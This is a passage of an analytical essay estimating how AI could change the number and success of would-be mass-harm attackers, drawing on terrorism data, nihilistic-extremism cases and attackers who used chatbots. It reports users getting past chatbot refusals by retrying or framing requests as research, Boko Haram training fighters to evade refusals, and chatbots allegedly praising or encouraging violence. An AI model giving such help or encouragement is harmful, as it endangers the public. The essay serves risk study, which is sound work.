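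The suicide results also can't simply be reversed to predict what happens when a method becomes easier. People in Britain already had gas in their kitchens at the moment of crisis. Someone with an AI adviser would still have to make the virus, and most impulses would pass before the work was done. But if AI shortened the work, more of the people who started would finish. By Righetti's dropout estimates, four times as many would last through a three-month project as through a twelve-month one. Anyone who puts in a month already counts as having made an attempt, so a shorter project raises P without raising N.

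People who weigh their chances could raise N in a different way. Someone may have thought about an attack calmly and rejected it because it would probably fail. Dugan and colleagues state the usual rule for such a person, who acts if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance of success and the cost is what failure would bring, such as prison. If success is worth four times as much to someone as failure would cost, that person acts once p exceeds 20 per cent. Raising p from 1 to 11 per cent would not change the decision, but raising it to 25 per cent would. The effect on N depends on how many people have their threshold between the old odds and the new ones. For a long project, the months of work are also a cost, and the attacker pays it even after a success.

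People act on the odds they believe they face, which may differ from the real ones. In 1972, American airports introduced stricter screening of passengers and baggage, but hijacking attempts on American flights did not fall. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers may have noticed metal detectors more readily than these earlier checks. If the same is true of biological weapons, a better AI system might change few decisions until news spread of a successful attack. A company that measured only the system's effect on laboratory success would not predict any resulting increase in attempts.

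### The elasticity of attempts

Economists describe this kind of response with an elasticity. The elasticity of attempts is the percentage change in the number of attempts when the chance of success rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a one per cent rise in the chance of success brings half a per cent more attempts. If the elasticity, ε, stays the same however far the odds rise, then

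N₁ = N₀ × (P₁ / P₀)^ε

where N₀ and P₀ are the values before the change, and N₁ and P₁ are the values after it. At an elasticity of zero, the number of attempts never changes. At an elasticity of one, doubling the chance of success doubles the number of attempts.

In Righetti's main AI scenario, the graduates' chance of success in the laboratory rises elevenfold, from 1 to 11 per cent, and their attempts double. The elasticity ε therefore satisfies 11^ε = 2, so it is log 2 / log 11, or about 0.29. (Dividing simple percentage changes doesn't work for changes this large, because the result depends on the direction. Going to the AI scenario, a 100 per cent rise in attempts divided by a 1,000 per cent rise in success gives 0.1, but going back gives 0.55.) His figures for people without science degrees imply almost the same elasticity, 0.30. His figures for biologists imply zero, because he doubles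 their laboratory success and leaves their attempt rate unchanged.

Risk is proportional to N × P, so it grows by a factor of (P₁ / P₀)^(1 + ε). For graduates, the new risk is 11 times the old risk at an elasticity of zero, about 23 times at 0.3 and 121 times at one. The table applies each elasticity to all three groups, using the central values from Righetti's main text.

| Elasticity of attempts | Attempts by graduates a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic from graduates | Yearly chance from all three groups |
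|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.8% | 5.3% |

Raising the elasticity from zero to one multiplies the total risk by about eight. That is a smaller effect than the thirtyfold difference between the attempt rates in Righetti's main text and his appendix. With the appendix's lower rates for all three groups, even an elasticity of one would give a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent.

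Righetti simulated the same interaction. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million kept them below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000. He warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate, and suggests that future models should directly link the attempt rate to the chance of success.

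### A value from hijackings

The hijacking figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity from real attacks. On flights from the United States, attempts fell to about a fifth of their former rate while the chance of success fell to a sixth, which gives an elasticity of about 0.9. The same calculation for hijackings to Cuba gives 1.3. Dugan and colleagues did not calculate either number.

Both values are probably too high for this purpose. The data exclude anyone whom a metal detector stopped at the security gate, so some of the fall in attempts was a change in what officials counted. The 1973 agreement with Cuba also made punishment more likely, which could have deterred people even if their chance of success had stayed the same. And most hijackers weren't terrorists. If Enders is right that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other attacks, the elasticity of terrorist hijackings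 could be high while the elasticity of terrorist attacks as a whole was close to zero.

An elasticity of exactly zero for epidemic attacks also seems unlikely. It would mean that nobody ever decided against such a weapon because it would probably fail, but the captured al-Qaeda memo advised members to set aside what was out of reach. A value of one seems high for a weapon that most violent people have little use for. Righetti's guess of 0.3 is reasonable, but no study of attackers has measured the elasticity.

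The elasticity may also not be a single value. Suppose three people a year would try whatever their chance of success, and 30 more would try if it were at least 5 per cent. Raising the chance from 1 to 4 per cent would add no attempts, so the elasticity would be zero. Raising it from 1 to 11 per cent would multiply attempts by 11, so the elasticity would be one. If an AI system left N unchanged, that would therefore be poor evidence that a somewhat better system would too.

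### Evidence that could narrow the range

Researchers could ask people convicted of plotting attacks which weapons they considered, how likely they thought they were to succeed and why they rejected the alternatives. Dugan and colleagues had no such data for hijackers and expected it to be especially hard to collect. Because the answers would come only from people who had plotted attacks, researchers would learn more about switching between weapons than about people who never started plotting.

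Printed guns might offer a natural experiment in countries where ordinary guns are hard to get. Researchers could compare the total number of planned attacks before and after the designs became widely available. If the total stayed the same while more plotters printed guns, printing mainly changed which weapon they chose. Cybercrime offers many more cases in which attacks became easier, although most of those attackers want money.

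A large increase in biological plots would show up in the record much sooner than a small one. START's event database includes about 0.4 people a year who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. If the chance of success rose elevenfold and the number of people rose in proportion (an elasticity of one), there would be more than four a year, and the increase would probably be visible within a year or two of people learning that success had become more likely. At an elasticity of 0.3, there would be about 0.8 a year, or eight expected cases over ten years instead of four. Even if nothing had changed, eight or more cases would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Delays in reporting could make an increase take even longer to detect.

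## Whether the number of people who want mass harm is changing

An average over the past few decades is a good forecast of N only if about as many people want mass harm now as did then. Rates of violence are often nonstationary, meaning that they change over time. For example, the rate of American serial killers has fallen sixfold since the 1980s.

### Waves of terrorism

The political scientist David Rapoport divided modern terrorism into four waves. Anarchists began the first around 1880, anti-colonial movements began the second in the 1920s, and left-wing revolutionaries began the third in the 1960s. The fourth, which is mainly religious, began in 1979. The first two waves each lasted about 40 years and the third somewhat less, so if the religious wave follows the pattern, it should be fading by now. But three finished waves are too few to establish a cycle.

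The waves matter for N because attackers' aims changed along with their causes. The left-wing groups of the 1970s mostly kidnapped, hijacked and assassinated to win attention, while the religious wave included Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which wanted to kill thousands. An analyst in 1985 who averaged attacks over the previous 50 years would have had little reason to expect a group like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda.

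Rates can also change much faster than this. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, as the Islamic State urged supporters abroad to attack where they lived. A forecast based on the years before the rise would have been too low for the next few years by a factor of at least three, and a forecast that assumed the rise would continue would also have been wrong. Bertolotti's *Jihadist Terrorism in Europe* counts 18 successful and failed attacks in the EU, Britain and Switzerland in each of 2021 and 2022, then 12, 15 and 12 in the next three years.

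### Fewer attacks, younger suspects

Terrorist attacks of all kinds in Western countries peaked at 176 in 2017 and fell to 53 in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. Deaths fell from 146 to 57 over the same period. The 2025 death toll was nearly four times that of 2024, but two attacks, in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, accounted for 29 of the 57 deaths.

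People acting alone carried out 93 per cent of the fatal attacks in the West over the last five years. In 2025, the institute could not tie 40 per cent of attacks to any group or ideology. It concedes that missing information partly explains this, but some attackers do have mixed or confused beliefs. The New Republic quoted Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, telling the Senate in 2020 about a "salad bar of ideologies".

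Suspects are also getting younger. Children and teenagers accounted for 42 per cent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, a threefold increase since 2021. Europol reports that 130 of the 486 people arrested for terrorist offences in the EU in 2025 were 18 or younger, and that the youngest was 12. Arrests in the EU rose from 426 in 2023 to 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025, even though attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025.

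Yet the jihadists who carry out attacks seem to be getting older. Bertolotti gives their median age as 24 in 2016 and 35 in 2025, but there were only 12 attacks in 2025, so a few attackers could shift that median a lot.

Both trends could be real if police stop most young plotters, because teenagers could then raise N considerably while adding few attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace finds that security services foiled 97 per cent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68 per cent of those by adults alone. Adult plots were therefore about 11 times as likely to go ahead as plots involving a minor.

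Police may also now be arresting teenagers whom they would once have ignored. The largest group of jihadist arrests in Europol's figures, 91 out of 347, was for spreading propaganda, and someone who shares a video hasn't taken a real step towards an attack.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI has a new category for some of these people, nihilistic violent extremism. Its definition, quoted in Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, covers people who act from "a hatred of society at large" and want to make society collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos. It also requires them to act in pursuit of political, social or religious goals. Parents for Peace, an organisation that helps people leave extremist movements, points out that this requirement fits badly with the word "nihilistic", since a nihilist believes no goal has meaning.

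Prosecutors began using the label in March 2025, according to PolitiFact. An early case involved Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager they accused of killing his mother and stepfather to fund a plot against President Trump.

Many of the cases involve an online network called 764. KTNV's *What the FBI wants you to know about '764'* reports that Bradley Cadenhead founded it in Texas at age 15 and named it after the first three digits of his postcode. Members befriend children on gaming and chat platforms, obtain sexual images of them, and use the images to blackmail them into hurting themselves on camera. Sharing the recordings raises a member's status in the group.

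764 is part of a loose network of online groups that call themselves the Com. Some of these groups focus on hacking and others on offline violence. In an essay published with the Global Terrorism Index, the political scientist Julie Chernov Hwang describes two of the violent ones, the Maniac Murder Cult, which began in Ukraine, and No Lives Matter, its English-language counterpart. Both require recruits to commit a crime, and more violent crimes bring higher status.

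### Mostly crimes against children

Few of the offences in these cases resemble an attempt at mass killing. The Los Angeles Times' *The online predator next door* (2026) describes three young men from the Los Angeles area who all faced child pornography charges and took plea deals. It also reports that investigators have linked this kind of predation to school shootings in Wisconsin and Tennessee, so the two kinds of crime overlap.

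The best available breakdown is by the researcher Marc-André Argentino. His *Beyond the Headlines* counts 194 arrests linked to the Com across 29 countries between 2020 and 2025. The table shows the main kinds of harm in those cases.

| Harm | Number |
|---|---|
| People harmed by sexual exploitation or coerced self-harm | 2,776 |
| Victims of "swatting" (false emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home) | 1,531 |
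| Victims of cybercrime | 646 |
| Victims killed | 14 |

Argentino considers these figures a gross underestimate, partly because courts restrict access to records about minors. He also warns that some of the people arrested were simply child abusers or hackers. The FBI likewise says that some members want sexual gratification, status or somewhere to belong.

Fourteen deaths can't show how many people wanted to kill. The figures also leave out attackers from outside the Com whom Argentino considers nihilistic, including a gunman in Minneapolis. A few such attackers matter more to an estimate of N than thousands of extortion victims. But they used ordinary weapons, and Argentino's figures don't show how many of them would have preferred more destructive ones.

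### More offenders or more investigations

The FBI had more than 250 investigations into 764 in May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025), and the Los Angeles Times reported more than 500 in September 2026. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the bureau had over 1,474 open cases in the whole nihilistic category, about 85 per cent more than at the start of the year if the increase refers to open cases. It cautions that these figures count investigations, not attacks or convictions.

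Arrests seem to have risen even faster. The Daily Wire's *FBI sees dramatic increase in arrests of nihilistic violent extremism individuals* reports a 490 per cent increase in the 2025 fiscal year. But the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in 'nihilistic violent extremism' arrests this year* reports that most of the cases involve 764, and that arrests related to 764 rose by only 20 per cent.

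These claims can't all describe the same arrests. Suppose there were 100 arrests in the earlier year, all related to 764. A 20 per cent rise would bring 764-related arrests to 120, while a 490 per cent rise would bring total arrests to 590, so 764 could account for at most about a fifth of the later arrests. The most likely explanation is that the FBI applied the new label to many people it would previously have put in another category or none. The label only came into use about halfway through that fiscal year. Researchers at the University of Nebraska Omaha found more than two dozen arrests from earlier years that would have fitted it, according to Just Security.

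More investigators can have the same effect. If 1,000 people commit these crimes every year and police go from catching 10 per cent of them to catching 30 per cent, arrests rise from 100 to 300 even though the number of offenders stays the same. All 56 of the FBI's field offices now investigate 764, and the bureau has issued public warnings that probably lead more parents to report it. The FBI's criminal arrests of all kinds rose by 80 per cent under its director, Kash Patel, according to figures that a senator cited in the National Herald's *FBI thwarted 1,100 potential attackers in 18 months, Kash Patel tells Senate*.

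The label is also politically disputed. Klippenstein argues in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* that the Trump administration wanted a term that would draw attention away from right-wing violence. Just Security calls that criticism overstated and says the term had probably been in development for years. If officials did move right-wing cases into the new category, it would grow without any increase in the total number of extremists.

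Some of the growth is probably real. 764 did not exist before 2021, and Argentino reports hundreds of imitators. That is reasonable evidence that more people are abusing children in this way, but much weaker evidence that more people want to kill on a large scale. Completed attacks are better evidence of that because police can hardly overlook them, and they have become much less common in the West since 2017. But this fall could also mean that police have become better at stopping attacks.

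### The Palm Springs bomber

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four others. He had asked an AI chatbot about explosives before the attack. In recordings that investigators attributed to him, he was angry that he had been born without his consent and called himself a pro-mortalist.

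Antinatalists believe it's wrong to have children because life brings suffering. Pro-mortalists go further and believe it is better to die than to go on living. Bartkus also drew on efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), whose followers want all life capable of suffering to end. Most people with such views don't advocate violence. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, with sending him about 80 kilograms of ammonium nitrate, but Park died in custody before trial.

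The FBI described Bartkus's thinking as nihilistic, but he had little in common with the members of 764. He wanted to end suffering, while they cause it for entertainment and status. A category that includes both is a poor basis for predicting who would want a weapon of mass destruction.

Bartkus is a counterexample to Kaufman's argument that people who want to end all suffering would not bother with small attacks, and so would be missing from the record. He bombed a clinic that symbolized birth, on a day when it had no patients. If others with his beliefs act as he did, they already appear in the record of ordinary attacks, and their rarity there is some evidence that few such people exist. But one case doesn't rule out that others are waiting for something more powerful.

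### Closer to indiscriminate weapons?

Olvera's objection that nobody can aim a virus matters little to someone who hates everyone. Such people also have no supporters to lose or community to protect.

The Maniac Murder Cult has shown signs of interest in poisons. According to Chernov Hwang, its list of crimes for recruits includes a category called "microbiology", which covers chemicals, poisons and biological weapons. One of its leaders, Mikhail Chkhikvishvili, pleaded guilty in an American court to soliciting attacks and sending instructions for making bombs and ricin. He had planned for members dressed as Santa Claus to give poisoned sweets to Jewish children and children from racial minorities. The person he was instructing to carry out the poisoning was an undercover FBI employee, so the case shows what Chkhikvishvili wanted but not that he could have found a real volunteer. Ricin and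 poisoned sweets also would not have started an epidemic.

The culture of these groups discourages long projects. Argentino calls performance the cornerstone of nihilistic extremism, because an act has little value to members without an audience. A stabbing can earn admiration within minutes, while making a virus would take months of private work, and the attacker might never get credit for an outbreak that looked natural. Someone could film the work or claim the outbreak afterwards, but police often catch these teenagers planning much simpler attacks, so they seem unlikely to get that far.

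In November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Congress that the most serious threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were still mostly intentions or early preparations, according to Report's *US intelligence says terrorist threats from Iran have increased* (2026).

Even a tiny share of the FBI's cases could matter, though. If one in a thousand of the 1,474 took real steps towards starting an epidemic, that would be one or two people, compared with START's worldwide count of about 0.4 people a year seeking biological agents other than toxins. Nobody has published data showing whether the share is one in a thousand or zero.

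### Choosing how far back to look

The simplest way to handle a changing rate is to use a shorter window. Suppose a country has recorded 14 plots in 50 years, with two in the first decade and then one, two, three and six in the decades that followed. The 50-year rate is 0.28 plots a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.47. The rate for the last ten years is 0.6, more than twice as high, but its interval is wider, from 0.22 to 1.3. The forecast for the next decade would be about three plots using the long window and six using the short one.

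If the underlying rate had never changed, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of six or more of the 14 plots falling in the last ten years, which suggests a real increase. The evidence is weaker if the analyst chose the ten-year window after noticing the six recent plots, because a cluster somewhere in the record is much more likely than a cluster in a decade chosen beforehand.

A compromise is to keep all the data but give older plots less weight. If each decade counts half as much as the one after it, the rate comes to 0.43 a year. How quickly the weights should shrink is a matter of judgement.

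#### Change-point models

A change-point model assumes that the rate was constant until some date and then jumped to a new value, and it estimates the date and both rates from the data. With the ten-year totals in the example, the best fit is a jump from 0.2 to 0.6 plots a year at the start of the last decade. This makes the totals about 6.6 times as likely as a constant rate would. But a jump from 0.17 to 0.45 ten years earlier makes them about 5.3 times as likely, so we can't tell from this model whether the current rate is 0.6 or 0.45. The model would also fit somewhat better than a constant rate even if the rate had never changed, because it has more values to adjust.

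A jump may also reflect only a change in record-keeping, such as the one that possibly occurred in the GTD around 1998. For example, an analyst who applied a change-point model to the FBI's count of nihilistic extremists would find a jump in 2025, when the category came into use.

#### Self-exciting models

Attacks also inspire other attacks. Bertolotti counts an attack as an imitation if an earlier attack in the preceding days inspired it. Imitations made up 56 per cent of jihadist attacks in Europe in 2021, 17 per cent in 2022, 58 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. There were 18 attacks in both 2021 and 2022, but the number of independent attacks rose from about eight to about 15.

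A self-exciting model, which seismologists use for aftershocks, builds this into the rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the rate of attacks at time t, and μ is the background rate of attacks that no earlier attack triggered. The sum covers every earlier attack, at times tᵢ. On average, each attack directly triggers α more, and β sets how fast its influence fades. If α is below one, the long-run average rate is μ / (1 − α).

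With six independent attacks a year and an α of 0.5, the average total is 12 attacks a year, which matches the 2025 figures. If α rose to 0.75, perhaps because videos of attacks spread more widely, the same six independent attacks would lead to an average total of 24. Attacks could therefore double without twice as many people coming to want mass harm on their own.

Clustering also makes the rate harder to estimate. When α is 0.5, the variance of the number of attacks over a long period is about four times what it would be if attacks were independent, so confidence intervals should be about twice as wide as those from the Poisson model.

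It is hard to tell imitation from a shared cause, since several attacks in quick succession may all be responses to the same war. Chernov Hwang describes a Telegram chat of ten people who admired mass killers. One member stabbed five people in Turkey, and within about a year four of the other nine also carried out attacks. The members may have encouraged one another, but people who already wanted to commit a massacre may also have sought each other out. Chernov Hwang names only three of the four, and elsewhere misidentifies the man who committed the 2022 Buffalo shooting, so the details need checking. Researchers also noticed this chat because its members carried out attacks, and similar chats whose members never attacked anyone would attract much less attention.

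Successful attacks may inspire more imitators than failures do, as Holden found for hijackings. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts succeed and each success inspires two more attempts. Each attempt then leads to 0.6 more on average, and because those attempts can inspire others, each hijacker who wasn't imitating anyone accounts for 2.5 attempts in total, including his own. If only 5 per cent succeed, the total is 1.1. Nobody knows whether biological attacks would spread like this. If they did, the rate of attempts before the first success would be a poor guide to the rate after it.

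## What the first attackers who used chatbots show

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, police and reporters have learned of more than 30 attacks and plots in which someone asked an AI system for help. These cases are the first direct evidence on whether AI changes who attacks. They are hard to interpret, because a person who would have attacked anyway may also ask a chatbot for help.

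### Two lists of cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has compiled a list of violent plots in Europe and North America in which terrorists or extremists used generative AI to prepare an attack. The list, in ICCT's *Tell Me How to Make a Bomb* (2026), excludes people who used AI only for propaganda. It has 12 incidents involving 15 people, so at least nine of the incidents involved one person acting alone. Six of the 12 were completed attacks, in which 12 people died. Eleven of the incidents date from 2025 or later.

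Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies, has a longer list. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a tracker of more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each list covers. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes cases from anywhere in the world, and it counts mass violence with no political aim as well as terrorism. One case outside ICCT's area, a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, killed at least a dozen people, about as many as died in all of ICCT's cases together. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the tracker links the bomb to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda, whose "in-house engineer" had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. A cell with its own engineer might well have managed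 without a chatbot. The tracker's 70 deaths occurred in cases where someone used AI, and nobody knows how many of those people would have lived if the attacker had not used it.

Both lists also depend on police searching a suspect's devices and telling the public what they find. When Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they announced that he had allegedly used AI. Officers and reporters now look for AI use, so the lists would grow even if attackers used it no more than before.

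### Information, company and encouragement

In some cases the chatbot mainly answered questions. On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US special forces soldier on leave, shot himself in a truck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The magazine Mother Jones, which analysed the ChatGPT conversations of the man charged with the attack, reported that he had been using the chatbot for at least a year. OpenAI gave much the same reply in both cases, saying that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and had not encouraged any crime.

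Answers like these add to N only if the person would have given up without them. Livelsberger had years of military training, and people carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed. But OpenAI's defence doesn't show that the answers made no difference, because someone who could have found the same facts elsewhere might have given up while searching.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed six people at the local secondary school and herself. Mother Jones reviewed ChatGPT conversations from June 2025 onwards in which she discussed guns, explosives, suicide and fantasies of a mass shooting. When ChatGPT refused a request, she often tried again and got an answer.

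OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it and later said the account had not met its threshold for a police referral. Van Rootselaar moved to a second account, which OpenAI told the Canadian government it had found only after police identified her as the attacker. OpenAI did not answer detailed questions from Mother Jones about the content of the chats.

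She may also have had human help. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, who lived 500 miles away in Washington state, for allegedly giving her advice and money during the last six months. Prosecutors say the two talked every day on the messaging platform Discord. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, Van Rootselaar was discussing weapons and targets with a person during the same period that she was discussing them with the chatbot, and there is no way to tell which mattered more. The Palm Springs bomber, a pro-mortalist who had asked a chatbot about explosives, also allegedly had a human supplier.

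AI has come closest to creating an attacker in cases where a chatbot may have encouraged someone. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai about the plan, and prosecutors read out replies that praised him. But he had applied for military jobs, apparently to get near the royal family, before he started talking to Sarai. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, sees the popularity of AI companions as a warning that chatbots could radicalise people in a new way, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

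A lawsuit against Google makes a stronger claim. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion and sent him, armed, to a site near Miami airport to cause a deadly crash. Ingram, in *The handler was the app*, dates the episode to the night of 29 September 2025. Nobody was hurt that night, but Gavalas killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

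If the father is right, Gavalas had no plan to hurt anyone until a chatbot gave him one, and he would add to N. Such people could matter even if they are extremely rare. If a chatbot had a billion users and led one in 100 million of them to attempt an attack each year, it would add ten attempts a year. But people with delusions have also attacked others because of voices they heard or messages they saw on television, so some of the ten might have become violent without a chatbot.

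### Boko Haram

The best evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, the Cambridge researcher whose interviews Bergen cites. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram from both of its main factions. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, began using AI in about 2023, after foreign Islamic State members arrived to train its fighters. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, former commanders said the trainers supplied laptops and paid AI subscriptions and taught fighters to get around refusals.

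Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that the factions set up specialist units to put fighters' questions to the chatbots. Fighters asked about captured weapons, explosives, drones and coming raids. One former member said the group used to send 200 men on a raid and might lose 60 of them, but had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. But when the army dug trenches around its bases and fighters used AI to learn how to jump them on motorcycles, 18 died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

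Boko Haram's insurgency is in its 17th year and has killed more than 35,000 people. The people asking chatbots questions were already attackers, so they don't increase the number of attackers, but they could increase the number of attacks. A force of 200 that sends out 20 men at a time can mount ten raids instead of one, which would raise what Murray and colleagues call attempts per attacker. Juelich did not count the raids, so it isn't known whether this happened.

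The study has serious limits, which Juelich acknowledges. She had no chat logs or company records and could not confirm several of the claims. Her interviewees believed AI had made them more effective, but the study can't show that it had. They had left the group and may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down what they did there.

*Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, published by tportal, relays the companies' responses from the New York Times. Anthropic said its models are built to refuse requests about violence, and that no company can stop every misuse alone. Google said Gemini's answers had not been specific enough to allow real misuse. OpenAI said such use breaks its rules and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards. Meta said the study mostly concerned older models. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply.

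### How many attackers would use a chatbot anyway

We should expect the number of attackers who use chatbots to rise even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults several times whether they have ever used ChatGPT. The table applies Pew's results for people under 30 to an invented case in which there are 50 young attackers every year, and they use chatbots as much as other people their age.

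| Survey | Under-30s who had used ChatGPT | Users among 50 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33% | 17 |
| February 2024 | 43% | 22 |
| Early 2025 | 58% | 29 |

The number of attackers who use ChatGPT rises by about three-quarters in less than two years, although nobody has become an attacker because of it. Teenagers, who make up a growing share of terrorism suspects, use chatbots at least as much. In a Pew survey in autumn 2025, 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used them.

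*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise in plots involving AI, which may reflect the spread of chatbots more than any change in terrorism. The same applies to a headline saying that most of a year's attackers had used AI.

A real effect would show up as a difference between attackers and other people of the same age. If u is the share of the population that uses chatbots and s is the share of attackers who do, the attack rate among users divided by the rate among non-users is

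[s / (1 − s)] / [u / (1 − u)]

When both shares are 58 per cent, the ratio is one, so users are as likely to attack as non-users. If 15 out of 20 attackers were users, the ratio would be about 2.2. But with only 20 attackers, 15 or more would be users by chance about 9 per cent of the time if the true ratio were one.

A high ratio also wouldn't prove that chatbots cause attacks. Lonely young men who spend most of their time online might be more likely than others both to talk to a chatbot and to attack someone. An analyst would need to compare attackers with people of similar age, sex and isolation, and nobody has published such a comparison.

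ICCT also counts only people who used a chatbot to plan an attack, which is a smaller group than people who have ever used ChatGPT. Suppose young people now take a fifth of their practical questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine, and attackers do the same. If about a fifth of attackers then used a chatbot in their planning, 50 attacks a year would produce ten cases. ICCT found 11 cases in about 22 months, or six a year, including plots that never led to an attack. That rate is lower than expected under the no-effect assumption, although ICCT surely missed some cases.

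The attack totals also support this. Terrorist attacks in Western countries have fallen by more than two-thirds since 2017, when chatbots were not yet in wide use. The six completed attacks ICCT lists come to about three a year. Even if none of those attackers would have acted without a chatbot, they would account for only about three of the 53 attacks in 2025. Ordinary variation from year to year could easily obscure an effect of that size.

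### Faster planning, and fewer people to ask

Many terrorism researchers think AI mostly helps people do what they were already doing. Graig Klein of Leiden University says in Modern Ghana that experts he had worked with agreed that AI was a "force multiplier" and was unlikely to bring new kinds of attack. A chatbot can search maps, translate documents and summarise manuals faster than a person, but attackers were scouting targets from their laptops years before ChatGPT. Guns and bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS, and the chatbot cases involve the same kinds of weapon.

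On this view, AI mainly affects P. Easier planning could also lead more people to try, depending on the elasticity of attempts, but none of the public cases clearly shows this. The effect would be hard to detect, because someone who began planning only because a chatbot made it easy would look the same in a police file as someone who had always meant to attack.

A different worry is that chatbots replace people who might have stopped an attack. Before chatbots, a lone attacker who needed advice often had to ask someone. In the 2010s, Islamic State members in Syria and elsewhere, whom researchers called virtual planners, guided supporters abroad by text message. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, says in El Mostrador's *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026) that AI has not replaced these planners, but that lone attackers now turn to chatbots for some of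 the same things. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used the coding tool Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

Each person an attacker has to ask for help may refuse, try to change his mind or turn out to be an informant. Suppose 100 people a year begin planning attacks and 40 of them ask someone for help. The people they ask talk a quarter of the 40 out of it and report another quarter to the police, which stops 20 plots. If half of the 40 ask a chatbot instead, and it neither dissuades nor reports anyone, only ten plots are stopped. Ten more plotters then carry on each year, even though the number who start planning is the same.

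Whether that raises N depends on where the count begins. If it includes everyone who starts planning, N stays the same and P rises. If it includes only people who acquire a weapon, N rises. Adding both effects to the same estimate would count the ten people twice.

The evidence for this worry is mixed. An accomplice allegedly helped Van Rootselaar, and people in online groups such as 764 encourage each other to do worse. Losing contacts like these might prevent some attacks. The chatbot's response also matters. A model that refuses, urges the user to get help and alerts a human reviewer could stop more plots than an accomplice would. In Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, but about a third gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent.

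### No known CBRN case

None of the attacks and alleged plots described here involved a CBRN weapon. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons at some point, but Juelich writes that its use of AI "remains conventional" (quoted in The Decoder). She sees this as a warning to take the possibility seriously.

Refusals alone don't seem to explain the absence. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. If many attackers had wanted a chemical weapon and lacked only the knowledge to make one, a few would probably have surfaced by now. This modestly supports the view that most attackers prefer guns and bombs, at least over crude chemical weapons.

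We can infer very little from the absence of biological weapons cases, because attempts were already so rare. At the rate in START's database, only about 0.7 people would seek a biological agent other than a toxin in 22 months. If half of them used a chatbot, we should expect fewer than 0.4 cases, and the chance of seeing none would be 69 per cent. If AI had tripled the rate and all the additional people had used it, we should expect 1.8 cases, with a 16 per cent chance of seeing none. Both chances are higher in practice, because many cases don't become public immediately.

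The first ricin case involving a chatbot, when it comes, will be equally weak evidence in the other direction. GNET cites an Indian institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, or nearly one a year, none with mass casualties. If half the people behind such cases now use chatbots, a case involving a chatbot should occur every two or three years even if AI has no effect on anyone's intentions.

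### What companies could tell police and researchers

Police files and court records cover people who went on to attack or came close. AI companies also have records of people who asked about attacks and then did nothing. Comparing the two would help show how many people with an interest in mass violence ever take a real step toward it, which is a source of uncertainty in every estimate of N.

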